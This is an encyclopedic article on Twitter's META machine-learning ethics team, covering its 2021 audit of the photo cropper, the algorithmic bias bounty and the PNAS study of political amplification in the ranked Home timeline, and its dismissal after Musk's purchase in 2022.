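# Twitter's META team under Rumman Chowdhury and its dismissal in 2022

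## The team and the two algorithms it examined

The researchers and engineers on Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team studied the harm that the company's own software might do. The team was unrelated to Facebook's owner, which took the name Meta only in October 2021. Machine learning programs are fitted to examples instead of following rules written by hand, and by 2021 such programs cropped the photographs on Twitter and chose which posts most users saw first. The team's best-known studies, both from that year, examined the photo cropper and the politics of the main feed. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team, according to a post by the statistician Kristian Lum that Gizmodo (2022) reproduced.

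### Origins and members

The team belonged to Cortex, Twitter's central machine-learning organisation, which also built the tools that other engineers used to train their models. It existed before Chowdhury became its director. In June 2019 it was a "newly assembled" team called Meta, whose job was to explore bias, fairness and accountability in the company's models, according to the notes to a TWIML podcast episode, *Productizing ML at Scale at Twitter with Yi Zhuang* (2019). According to a biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Luca Belli, a mathematician by training, co-founded the team and led its research.

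Ariadna Font Llitjós, usually called Ari Font, came to Twitter from IBM and ran the larger machine-learning platform group that included the team. She made responsible AI a company-wide objective, and Tech Barcelona's *TB Members Calling #92* says this allowed her to expand the ethics team. The profile was published after Font founded her own AI startup and is flattering, but the hiring in 2021 supports this claim.

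As part of the rebuilding, Twitter advertised for a director. In the advertisement, *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*, it asked for someone who had managed at least five engineers or researchers and could work with lawyers, policy staff and social scientists as well as programmers. Twitter hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. She had left Accenture in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a startup meant to speed up companies' internal audits of their models. Two months later Twitter hired her team away from Parity, she told Tech Brew in the interview *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*. The Next Web's *Twitter will reveal how its algorithmic biases cause 'unintended harms'* (2021) dates her appointment to February 2021.

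Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she had not been looking for a job. Before accepting, she asked to speak to people across the company, including the chief technology officer. She looked for regular access to its leaders, measures of success beyond user numbers and revenue, and a decent reaction to bad news.

Jutta Williams, who had worked at Google and Facebook, became the team's product lead. Lum, known for research on machine learning in criminal justice, became head of research, and Sarah Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, joined as a consultant. According to eMarketer's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?*, the new arrivals were among the industry's biggest critics. Kyra Yee, a research engineer, was there before Chowdhury. Irene Font Peradejordi, who studied users, joined in 2021, a few weeks before the team began planning a public contest to find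 bias in the cropper.

### The programme of April 2021

On 14 April 2021 Twitter announced a company-wide programme called Responsible Machine Learning, with the META team in charge. Williams and Chowdhury wrote the announcement. As Marketing Magazine listed them, its four commitments were:

- to take responsibility for the company's algorithmic decisions;
- to seek equity and fairness in their outcomes;
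- to be open about the decisions and how Twitter arrived at them;
- to give users agency and a choice of algorithm.

These commitments were so broad that Twitter could hardly break them, but it was more specific about three analyses it promised for the coming months. Rappler listed them as a test of the photo cropper for racial and gender bias, a fairness assessment of the main feed's recommendations across racial groups, and a study of what the feed recommended from different political ideologies in seven countries.

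The announcement came after Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics group, in February. Critics often accused technology companies of setting up ethics programmes to head off regulation. Mitchell nonetheless praised Twitter's approach, The Next Web reported.

### What the team could do

The team's main tool was the algorithmic audit, a systematic test of whether an automated system treats groups of people differently or harms them. Chowdhury first had the staff responsible for a model answer questions about it, and their answers determined whether it was rated high, medium or low risk. Her team would then test the model with those staff, looking at the issues the questions had raised. Twitter later advertised for a *META AI Risk and Security Lead* to make this a standing practice, with a catalogue of the problems found and a yearly report on model risk.

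The team could make recommendations after an audit, but its authority went no further. In the April announcement, Twitter asked the team to assess harms and help the company decide which to tackle first, and warned that the results might not always lead to visible product changes. Neither job advertisement mentions a power to block or withdraw a model. Chowdhury wanted her staff to act as "trusted consultants" to the engineers. She also thought that a team inside a company had a duty to change the company's products, since academics could write the papers just as well.

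The team therefore depended heavily on Twitter's executives. The best-documented case is the 2021 contest. Chowdhury took the idea to Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, who approved it. She and Williams then met Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, who gave his approval in a tweet. The team still had to work out details with the legal, information-security and marketing staff and find a budget. Williams got past several delays by reminding people that Agrawal supported the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. No American law obliged Twitter to open its algorithms to anyone, so the executives could just as easily have refused.

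The team's work was also bound to conflict with the business goals of the colleagues whose models it examined. Twitter acknowledged this when it advertised for a director who would help others see the trade-offs between fairness and business metrics. Much of the company's machine learning was used to personalise each user's feed, and the models behind the feed predicted engagement (likes, replies and reposts). If the team found that such a model did harm, Twitter might have to give up some engagement to fix it. Chowdhury said the usual complaint against her field was that such reviews stifle innovation, and answered that engineers build faster when they know where the limits are. In 2021, about three months into her job as director, she told Tech Brew that she had found many allies at Twitter because the company already tried to measure the health of conversations as well as the number of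 users.

### The photo cropper

Twitter cropped the photo previews in its feed to keep them uniform and fit more posts on a screen. Until 2018 the software cropped around the most prominent face it detected, or around the middle of the picture if it detected none. It missed some faces and detected others that were not there. In January 2018 Twitter announced a replacement based on saliency, meaning how likely a person is to look at a given part of a picture.

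Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers, which record where people's eyes come to rest. Faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast draw the most attention. A saliency model is a program trained on such recordings to score each part of a new picture for saliency. The best models of the time were too slow for a site that received millions of images a day, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller network to imitate larger ones, then removed the parts that needed a lot of computing but added little accuracy. The two steps made cropping ten times faster, enough to handle every picture on upload.

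Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe what happened next to each picture:

1. The software laid a grid of points over the picture, and the model gave each point a saliency score.
2. It took the point with the highest score as the focal point and passed it to a cropping routine, together with the shape of preview needed. The routine ran once for every shape, because phones and computers display different ones.
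3. It compared the scores on the left half of the picture with those on the right. If the two halves nearly matched, it ignored the focal point and cropped to the centre.
4. Otherwise it trimmed either the height or the width, never both, and kept the focal point inside the crop, as near the middle as the edges of the picture allowed.

If a picture is 1,600 pixels wide and 4,000 tall, a 16:9 preview shows its full width but only a band 900 pixels high, centered on the focal point where possible. If the focal point is 1,000 pixels from the top, the band runs from 550 to 1,450. If it is only 200 pixels from the top, a centered band would extend past the edge, so the preview shows the first 900 pixels instead. In both cases, the preview cuts out a second face near the bottom of the picture.

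That second face may have scored only slightly lower, since Yee and colleagues found that the scores of different people in one picture usually differ very little. Choosing the highest-scoring option, however small its lead, is called argmax selection. It gives the same crop every time, so everyone who posts the same group photograph leaves out the same person. Other croppers use the whole map of scores, for instance by choosing the crop with the largest total.

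The training data was also a concern, because the volunteers in eye-tracking studies are often college students. Williams told Tech Brew that the method amounted to multiplying an unconscious bias a hundred million times. Her objection applies even to a perfectly accurate model, because if people look at some faces sooner than others, the model will favor those faces when it crops.

### The Home timeline

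The Home timeline was Twitter's main feed. It originally showed users posts that the accounts they followed had written or passed on (retweeted), with the newest first. Anyone could work out why a post appeared where it did, because its position depended on when a followed account had written or retweeted it.

In 2016 Twitter introduced a ranked version of its feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that its models estimated how likely a user was to like, retweet or reply to each post. The models based these estimates on the post's content (such as its topic or whether it had a picture), the user's past behaviour, reactions to the author's earlier posts, and how often the user had engaged with that author. Further models and hand-written rules then adjusted the order. An older post could therefore appear above a newer one. The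 ranked feed also included posts from strangers, typically because someone the user followed had liked them. Likes did not bring posts into the newest-first feed in this way.

Users of the phone apps could switch back to seeing the newest posts first, but the apps returned to the ranked feed after a period of inactivity, and other versions of Twitter did not offer the choice. Both feeds carried advertisements and were subject to the rules on banned content. Twitter kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on the newest-first feed from the start, and the later political study used them for comparison.

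The cropper was one model followed by a short routine. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, written after interviews with Chowdhury and Williams, described the ranked feed as a set of interconnected models, sometimes dozens, with weights that kept changing. Chowdhury contrasted this with computer security, where investigators who find how an attacker got in can usually reconstruct what went wrong. Investigators who find a bias in a feed often learn little about its cause.

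### The complaints of September 2020

The cropper drew public attention by accident, before Chowdhury arrived. On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, was posting on Twitter about the video service Zoom, whose virtual backgrounds failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland, who is white, posted a picture of the two of them side by side. On phones, Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides and posted the picture again, and the preview still showed him, according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020).

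Over the weekend thousands of people joined in. The most widely shared picture was a tall strip with former president Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then leader of the Senate, separated by white space. The preview showed McConnell. Other users tried two photographs of Michael Jackson, and the preview showed the one in which his skin was lighter.

None of these posts could establish a pattern, because people share the surprising results and forget the rest. Some users recognized this and began counting results. One ran 92 trials with lighter- and darker-skinned faces from a research collection, which Yee and colleagues later considered too few to settle the question. Users also complained about previews that showed a woman's body but cut off her head, and about having no say in how their pictures were cropped.

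Dantley Davis, Twitter's head of design and research, first considered whether facial hair might explain Madland's result, then wrote that he was as frustrated as everyone else. The company replied that its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, but that it had "more analysis to do", according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020).

Twitter described those tests on 1 October 2020 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. Its staff had joined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face had the highest saliency score. They did this 200 times for each of four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a cropper that selected white faces 55% of the time could easily have appeared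 unbiased.

The company said that not publishing the test at the time was an oversight. It promised to do a more rigorous analysis and share the findings, and said it was looking for ways to release the code. It also promised to rely less on automatic cropping, so that people would usually see exactly how an image would appear to their followers before posting it. Chowdhury was in talks with Twitter around this time, and she later cited its handling of the affair as an example of the reaction to bad news that she had been looking for.

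## The audit of the photo cropper and the public bias bounty

On 19 May 2021, Twitter published the analysis it had promised. Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat of the META team had worked on it with Shubhanshu Mishra, from another research group at the company. Twitter's post *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the main results and linked to the full paper and the code, so outsiders could repeat the tests.

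### The test for racial and gender bias

The researchers needed photographs of people whose race and gender were already on record, because software that guesses them makes errors. They collected 4,073 pictures of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and converted the ethnic groups recorded there into US census categories. After they dropped the smallest groups, four remained: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

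Four groups make six pairings. For each pairing, Yee and colleagues drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and ran the saliency model. The person whose photo contained the highest-scoring point won. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point, from about seven in Twitter's test before launch. That margin covers only the error from the random drawing of photos from the set. Each of the 213 white women came up about 47 times in every pairing she was part of, and more draws could not show how often a different 213 would have won.

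The researchers judged the results by demographic parity: when two people from different groups compete for the crop, each group should win half the time. The model fails the test for group *a* against group *b* if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here A is a person's group, and R = 1 means that the highest-scoring point fell on that person. The fraction is the share of contests that group *a* wins divided by the share that group *b* wins, and ε is the tolerated shortfall.

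Twitter reported the results as departures from 50%. The departures were 8 points in favour of women over men, 4 in favour of white people over Black people, 7 in favour of white women over Black women, and 2 in favour of white men over Black men. The widest gap in the paper is between white women and Black men.

| Contest | Winner's share | Loser's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women against Black men | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.57 |
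| Women against men | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| White women against Black women | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| White people against Black people | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| White men against Black men | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |

The ratio for race is 46 divided by 54, or 0.85, and for gender 42 divided by 58, or 0.72. Whether these count as failures depends on ε, which the paper does not set. If ε is 0.2, a ratio of 0.8 or lower fails, so the model fails on gender but passes on race. If ε is 0.1, it fails on both, and only the comparison between white and Black men passes.

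The gender result ran against some of the complaints, since users had reported crops that favoured men over women.

### Why some faces won

In a variant of the experiment, Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and then compared the scores. Women kept their advantage over men. The racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men, with Black men now favored over white men. Since the photos were the same, the model's score for each face must have depended partly on what was next to it.

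The researchers suggested contrast as the explanation. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, and joining two of them surrounds each face with more darkness, which makes lighter skin stand out. The highest-scoring point was also sometimes an eye, and dark eyes contrast more with light skin. Women's faces may have more internal contrast than men's, partly because of make-up. The paper calls these explanations speculative and adds that contrast would not excuse the outcome. The researchers also did not check whether the eye-tracking recordings themselves are biased towards some faces, which was Williams's objection to the whole method.

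They found some support for the contrast explanation in 92 trials that Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning researcher, had run on Twitter in September 2020. The faces in those trials were set against plain white, and the cropper chose the Black faces more often, as the explanation predicts. Prabhu later ran a much larger test with two colleagues, Whaley and Birhane, described in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. They used the same collection of standardised portraits to build 3,000 tall strips in the shape of the Obama and McConnell picture, 500 for each pairing. This time the cropper chose white women over Black women in 409 of 500 strips and over Black men in 448. It chose white men over Black men in 294. Black women and white men came out almost even.

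So in the contests that white women won, the racial gap was far wider than in Twitter's audit, and there were no dark backgrounds to explain it. Contrast within the face could still play a part. Google's and Apple's croppers mostly favoured Black faces on the same strips. Prabhu and colleagues warned that a change of lighting, background or picture shape could transform the results, and that anyone who wanted a particular answer could easily produce it. Twitter's four-point gap is best read as a result for one set of celebrity photos rather than a fixed property of the model.

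Argmax selection, which always takes the highest score, made small differences matter more. Suppose the model scores two people in a picture at 0.51 and 0.49. A cropper that chose between them at random, in proportion to their scores, would show the second person in about 49 of every 100 uploads. Twitter's cropper would never show that person. If the picture spread widely, many people would see the same face and might connect the event pictured with that person alone. Yee and colleagues named this effect argmax bias but left measuring it to later work.

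They considered other ways to pick the point. Choosing at random would make previews unpredictable and would sometimes centre the crop on a dull part of the picture. Averaging the scores could centre it on the empty space between two people.

### Why parity was not enough

Yee and colleagues argued that the cropper would have been a bad idea even if a better formula had brought every contest to 50–50. Their main concern was representational harm, which comes from how people are shown or left out rather than from being denied a job or a loan. Demographic parity measures only how often each group appears, not what the picture means. Their example was a photo of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, who might be software engineers or criminals. A cropper could satisfy demographic parity while picking the darker-skinned person in every picture of criminals and the lighter-skinned person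 in every picture of engineers.

The paper also objected that automatic cropping gave users no say in how their pictures were cropped. The software assumed that every picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that eye-tracking data can predict it. But people who post pictures of themselves may have a different view of what matters in them. The paper recommended that Twitter show pictures whole where possible and otherwise give users more control over the crop.

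Twitter had promised to rely less on the cropper in October 2020, before the researchers had collected their photos, but the audit strengthened the case for the change. In March 2021 Twitter began testing phone apps that showed photos with standard proportions in full, and in May it released the change to everyone, along with an accurate preview for people composing a post. It concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people". In September 2021 a company spokesperson told Tech Brew that the cropper's retirement was still in progress and that Twitter was working on bringing uncropped photos to its website.

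### Crops on women's bodies

Critics called the previews that cut off women's heads an automated "male gaze", a term from film theory for showing women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. To test the complaint, Yee and colleagues randomly selected 100 photos of men and 100 of women that were at least a quarter taller than wide and had more than one high-scoring area. At most 3 of the 100 crops for each gender missed the head, and in those cases the crop centered on something like the number on a sports jersey. Twitter reported finding no evidence of objectification bias.

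Prabhu and colleagues got a very different result. They noticed that many of the pictures users had complained about came from red-carpet events, and traced them to the photo albums of Disney's television division. From seven albums they took 336 full-length photos of women in front of backdrops covered in logos. Twitter's cropper cut 138 of them, or 41%, in a way that resembled the male gaze. The rate ranged from 19% for an Emmy awards album to 79% for one from the ESPYs, an American sports award.

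Chance cannot explain the gap between 3% and 41%. With 100 photos, a result of 3 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8% or 9%. The choice of photos explains much more of the gap. Twitter did not require the photos in its sample to show the whole body or include any writing, and a tall portrait may show little below the shoulders. In the red-carpet photos, the face was small and there were dozens of logos that could pull the crop away from it. Both teams found the same cause: the model cropped toward lettering and logos that happened to be near the woman's body. Neither figure gives the rate for Twitter as a whole, because nobody knows how many pictures there looked like either sample.

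The photos only partly explain the failures, however. Apple's model kept the face in all 336, and Google's cut into it in only three, so a cropper could handle such pictures. Why Twitter's model focused so strongly on logos is still unclear, and the researchers listed the question under *Future research directions*. Yee and colleagues had tested whether the model favored women's bodies, and their answer to that question holds up. But they also wrote that a viewer sees only the crop and knows nothing about jersey numbers, so the harm can occur whatever the cause. By that standard, a 41% failure rate on a common type of picture is a serious fault, and their sample was badly suited to finding it.

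### The rules of the bounty

Yee thought the audit was decent but narrow, with race reduced to Black and white, and wanted outsiders to be able to report problems that the team had not thought of. Three years earlier, at the hacker conference DEF CON, Chowdhury had thought of paying people to report bias, as companies often pay hackers to report security flaws. Such a contest is now called a bias bounty. In June 2021 the conference's AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, was inviting proposals, and the team had about four weeks to plan a bounty.

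Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) set an entry period of 30 July to 6 August. The company released the saliency model again, with the code that used its highest-scoring point to crop an image. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a company that runs security bounties, could take part. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), each entry needed a written account of the harm, code to reproduce it and a suggested score, and had to go well beyond the audit's findings.

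Chowdhury said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that the scoring rubric was the hardest part to design. People disagree about what is harmful and how much, whereas a hacker either gets into a system or does not. The team gave each type of harm base points, then adjusted them for the severity of the harm, the number of users affected, how likely the harm was (or, for doctored pictures, how easy it was to cause), and the quality of the argument and evidence. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more base points than damage to reputation, mental health or income. Harm from ordinary pictures also earned more than harm from pictures doctored to exploit the model.

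An entry by Anita Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shows how this worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, took photos from Dollar Street, a collection of household objects and rooms from homes around the world, labelled by income. Verő joined pictures from the poorest and richest quarters of the collection, as the audit had done with faces. The model tended to pick the poorer homes' rooms, which were more cluttered, and the richer homes' objects, which were shinier and had more logos. Verő scored the entry as follows:

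- **Base points:** 20 for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputation, which makes 63.
- **Factors:** 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affected users, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity, which Verő added up to 6.3.
- **Total:** 63 × 6.3 = 396.9, before any extra points for creativity.

This was Verő's own estimate, and the entry won none of the five prizes. Twitter never published the judges' scores, even for the winners.

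The team had eight entries when Williams went to bed on the last evening and four times as many by morning, with less than 48 hours to grade them. The team read them first and passed them to four judges: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, who had co-founded the AI Village; Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation; Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai; and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security. Members of the team liked some entries that scored too low to win, so they added honourable mentions for them.

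### The winning entries

The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL. He used StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic faces, to vary artificial faces and see which versions the model scored higher, according to Screenshot Media's *Twitter's image cropping algorithm favours "slim, beautiful and light-skinned faces"*. The scores tended to rise as a face became younger, slimmer and lighter or warmer in skin tone.

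This design had an advantage over the audit because two versions of one generated face differ much less than two celebrity photos, which vary in clothing, lighting and background as well as in the people they show. The control was still imperfect, since a generator that makes a face look younger may also smooth its skin. Kulynych told ZDNet in *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* that work done this fast could produce false positives, but he thought the speed was worth it because it encouraged people to report as many harms as possible early on.

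HALT AI, a startup in Toronto, won the second prize of $1,000. It found that the cropper tended to leave out people with white or grey hair, and people in wheelchairs, whose heads are lower in a group photo than those of people standing. The audit could not have found the problem with wheelchairs, since its photos were placed side by side and it covered only race and gender. A news report, *Twitter shares results of algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, puts this prize at $2,000, but that would bring the total to $8,000, whereas Twitter paid $7,000.

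Roya Pakzad, who founded the technology and human rights organisation Taraaz, came third and received $500. She made memes with the same text in English and Arabic, and found that the model was biased towards the Latin script. A post can lose its meaning if the preview cuts off the words, so the bias could affect Arabic speakers regardless of who was in the picture.

Two other entries each won $1,000. Vincenzo di Cicco, a machine-learning engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by testing emoji in different skin tones. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported that the model favoured the lighter ones. An anonymous entrant won the prize for the most generalisable finding by showing that nearly invisible pixels could steer the crop, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young,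 pretty white people*. Someone could use such pixels to decide whom a preview left out, without viewers noticing any change to the picture.

### What critics said

The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, followed the contest closely and liked much of it. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, praised the extra points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community and for looking at more than one marginalised group, but objected to the points for the number of people affected. Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that small groups often suffer the worst harm, and that a rubric that rewards large numbers discourages people from looking for bias against, for example, trans people.

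The rubric did have this tilt, though it may have been slight. If Verő had put the affected-users factor at 1.0 instead of 1.3, the total would have fallen by 18.9 points, or about 5%. HALT AI also won second prize with a finding that partly concerned wheelchair users. But entrants chose their subjects before anyone awarded points, so the rubric could have discouraged some entries, and no one can count those. The scores are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much the factor mattered among the entries submitted.

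The group expanded its criticism in a January 2022 report, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, in which Kenway, François and colleagues used Twitter's contest as a case study. According to Kucenko and colleagues' summary, the report criticised Twitter for leaving terms in the rubric undefined and for giving nothing to the users who had raised the alarm in 2020. Kenway and colleagues also thought the cropper was a low-risk choice because users had already exposed its faults, Twitter had published an audit of it and partly retired it, and the code was open, so the company had no trade secrets to lose.

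This last criticism is largely right. The winners found real faults, but by then most people on phones no longer saw the crops, so fixing those faults would have helped few users. Williams had also answered colleagues' worries about trade secrets by pointing out that the code was already public, and a model that still mattered to the business would have been harder to release. Still, the contest brought Twitter bad press, including an NBC News headline that its "racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic".

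The cropper was also unusually easy to hand over to outsiders, since anyone could run it on their own pictures. But the ranked Home timeline depended on private records of users' likes and follows, so the team had to study it from inside the company.

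## The study of political amplification

In October 2021 Twitter released a study of whether its ranked Home timeline gave some politicians and news sources more exposure than others. The journal PNAS published it that December, with five of the six researchers listed under the META team. Huszár and colleagues had conceived the study in November 2019, and PNAS received the paper on 11 December 2020, about two months before Chowdhury joined as director. When Twitter promised a seven-country study of political recommendations in April 2021, PNAS had already had the paper for four months.

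### The control group

The control group was the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on the newest-first feed since 2016. The company assigned new accounts to it at random. It maintained the group for business reasons, to check whether ranking changes worked. The researchers compared the control group with a random sample of users with the ranked feed, equal to 4% of all accounts. In June 2020 the control group held 11.6 million accounts and the ranked sample 46.5 million. These figures include dormant accounts and bots, and only about 12% of the accounts logged in on a given day.

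The random assignment matters because people who choose the newest-first feed differ from other users. In a later survey of American users, they were slightly older, more often had a college education and relied on the site more for news. Comparing people who had chosen their own feed would have mixed up these differences with the effect of ranking. Some people in the ranked group switched to the newest posts for a while, but the researchers still counted them as ranked users, which probably made the difference between the feeds look smaller than it was.

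### Reach and the amplification ratio

The reach of a set of tweets is the number of users who encountered at least one of them in the Home timeline on a given day. A user who saw ten tweets from the same party that day therefore counts once. Twitter's apps recorded an encounter when at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second.

The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups. For a set of tweets *T*, Huszár and colleagues define it as

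a(T) = [ (R_ranked + 1) / (4 × R_control + 1) − 1 ] × 100%

R_ranked is the reach of *T* in the ranked sample and R_control its reach in the control group. The 4 corrects for the ranked sample being four times as large as the control group, and the added ones keep the ratio defined when nobody in the control group saw the tweets. If 1,000 control users and 8,000 ranked users saw a party's tweets, the ratio is almost exactly 100%, so a ranked user was twice as likely to see them. The October 2021 version has + 4 instead of + 1 at the end of the denominator, which would put equal reach slightly below 0%, but the difference is negligible with audiences this large.

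The larger a party's audience in the control group, the lower its maximum possible ratio. If half the control group already sees a party's tweets every day, the party cannot score above 100%, because even if ranking showed its tweets to every user, their reach would only double. The party data that Twitter offered to other researchers contains the ratios but not the audience sizes, so outsiders could not check whether this limit lowered some parties' scores.

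### Legislators in seven countries

The researchers collected 3,634 accounts of members of the national legislatures of the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. Their first results covered only the American and British legislatures. Twitter's public policy staff objected to this, and the researchers added every country with at least 100,000 accounts in the control group and a reliable list of legislators' usernames. Turkey had enough users, but the researchers could find accounts for only 110 of its 600 members of parliament.

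The researchers used legislators' tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020, including replies and retweets with added comments. They excluded plain retweets because several legislators might retweet the same tweet, and they counted politicians' reach only within their own country.

Every party gained from ranking, and some reached more than three times the audience they had on the newest-first feed. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

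Being in government does not explain the pattern, since it held for both the British Conservatives, who governed, and the Canadian Conservatives, who were in opposition. The results also stayed much the same when the researchers removed prime ministers and other senior politicians from the British and Canadian data, so a few famous leaders did not produce the pattern.

The researchers also tested the common belief that ranking favours political extremes. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Spain's Vox and Germany's Die Linke and Alternative for Germany, generally gained less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

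### Why parties differed when politicians did not

The researchers repeated the comparison for individual politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Scores varied widely within each party. Some politicians gained up to 400%, while others reached fewer people on the ranked feed than on the newest-first one. But the researchers found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and amplification, even in Canada, where the Conservatives as a group had a large lead.

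Both results can be true because reach is the number of different people reached, and two politicians may reach the same people. Suppose there are 1,000 users in each feed and two parties with two members each. Every politician reaches 100 users on the newest-first feed and 200 on the ranked feed, so each has an amplification score of 100%. Party A's members reach the same 100 users on the newest-first feed but separate groups of 200 on the ranked feed, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400. Party B's members reach separate groups of 100 on the newest-first feed but the same 200 users on the ranked feed, so the party's reach stays at 200.

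| | Users reached, newest-first | Users reached, ranked | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Party A | 100 | 400 | 300% |
| Party B | 200 | 200 | 0% |

The parties' scores are 300 points apart although the feed treated all four politicians alike.

A party's score also depends more on members with large audiences, whereas the individual comparison gives an obscure backbencher the same weight as a minister. The published results do not separate this effect from that of overlapping audiences, but they rule out a similar extra boost for each right-wing politician. The individual result is the relevant one for a candidate who wants equal treatment, but a voter's chance of hearing from a party at all depends on the party's combined reach, which the feed increased more for the right.

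### News sources in the United States

Legislators write only a small part of the political content on Twitter, so the researchers also studied tweets in which anyone linked to an American news source. They removed sports, recipes and other non-political articles where they could. They first sorted the sources by ratings from AllSides, a company that places news outlets on a left-to-right scale. When colleagues elsewhere at Twitter doubted that one set of ratings was reliable enough, the researchers added a second from a similar company, Ad Fontes Media. The AllSides ratings covered about 100 million tweets and the Ad Fontes ratings about 89 million.

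With the AllSides ratings, partisan sources gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained marginally more than the partisan left, which scored 12%. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left scored noticeably lower than the other categories, at 10.5%. The others were close together, though neutral sources gained somewhat less than the rest.

The two companies largely agree about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tends to rate those on the left as more neutral than AllSides does. For example, it rates the opinion pages of *The New York Times* as neutral, while AllSides puts them on the left. Ad Fontes's left category is narrower, and its most-seen sources included the *Daily Beast*, *Slate* and *The Intercept*. The low score therefore applies to a different set of outlets from the 12%.

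The news results show the same pattern as the party results, but weakly. Outlets in the same category also differed a good deal. AllSides rates both Vox and BuzzFeed as left, yet Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed lost 2%.

### Limits of the experiment

The two groups were not fully separate. Control users saw whatever the accounts they followed retweeted, and most of those accounts used the ranked feed. If ranking helped a tweet spread, some of the extra retweets also reached the control group. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the measured differences, so their figures would probably understate the effect of ranking. That is plausible for each party's score, but the measured gap between two parties could be too small or too large, depending on whose tweets spread more through retweets.

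The ranking also kept changing, partly because Twitter used the experiment to improve it. The results cover four and a half months of 2020, in the first year of the pandemic. The newest-first feed favours people who post often, so it is not a neutral standard. Control users still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

All six researchers had worked for Twitter or been paid to advise it, and three had a financial interest in the company. Twitter's communications, investor relations and policy staff had to approve the paper before publication, but the researchers wrote that none of the reviewers asked for changes. The company also gained little from a finding of political imbalance. Still, outsiders could obtain only aggregated data, which let them replot the main results but not repeat the analysis on the users' records.

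### Design or behaviour

The evidence that Twitter deliberately built its feed to favour the right is poor, though the results are easy to read as proof of it. The researchers' description of what the ranking models took into account does not mention party. A rule favouring right-wing parties would probably have shown up in the scores of individual politicians. It would also have had to work in six countries with different parties and languages, while giving less help to the far right.

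Twitter said at the time that the study showed what was happening but not why. It considered amplification a problem if it resulted from preferential treatment built into the algorithm rather than from how people interacted with it. This distinction is hard to apply to a system that learns from those interactions. Twitter's engineers chose to rank tweets by predicted engagement, and if one side's tweets attract more engagement, that choice favours that side, whatever the engineers intended.

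Users' behaviour could have produced the gap in several ways. Huszár and colleagues pointed to research suggesting that parties use Twitter differently. Their supporters may also differ in how they pass tweets on. Since likes carried tweets to strangers only on the ranked feed, a party whose supporters liked its tweets more than they retweeted them would score higher. Opponents could have the same effect by replying to tweets they disliked.

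The 2020 data has not shown which of these explanations is right. Twitter said it needed to analyse the root causes before deciding on any changes. The META team had not finished its dashboard for tracking party amplification when the company dismissed the team.

### Evidence from after Musk's purchase

Later studies by outside researchers looked for the same tilt in the feed under Musk. The one closest to the old system began on 2 November 2022, days after he took over. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts that followed other users but never liked or posted anything. Twice a day, each account saved the first 50 tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average author in the ranked feed was about 0.12 further right than in the chronological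 feed. The difference between accounts that followed mostly left-leaning users and those that followed mostly right-leaning users was 1.54, about 13 times as large. The ranked feed also nearly doubled the share of tweets by politicians, from 2.9% to 5.4%. The study had only 18 usable accounts, but its results fit those of 2020.

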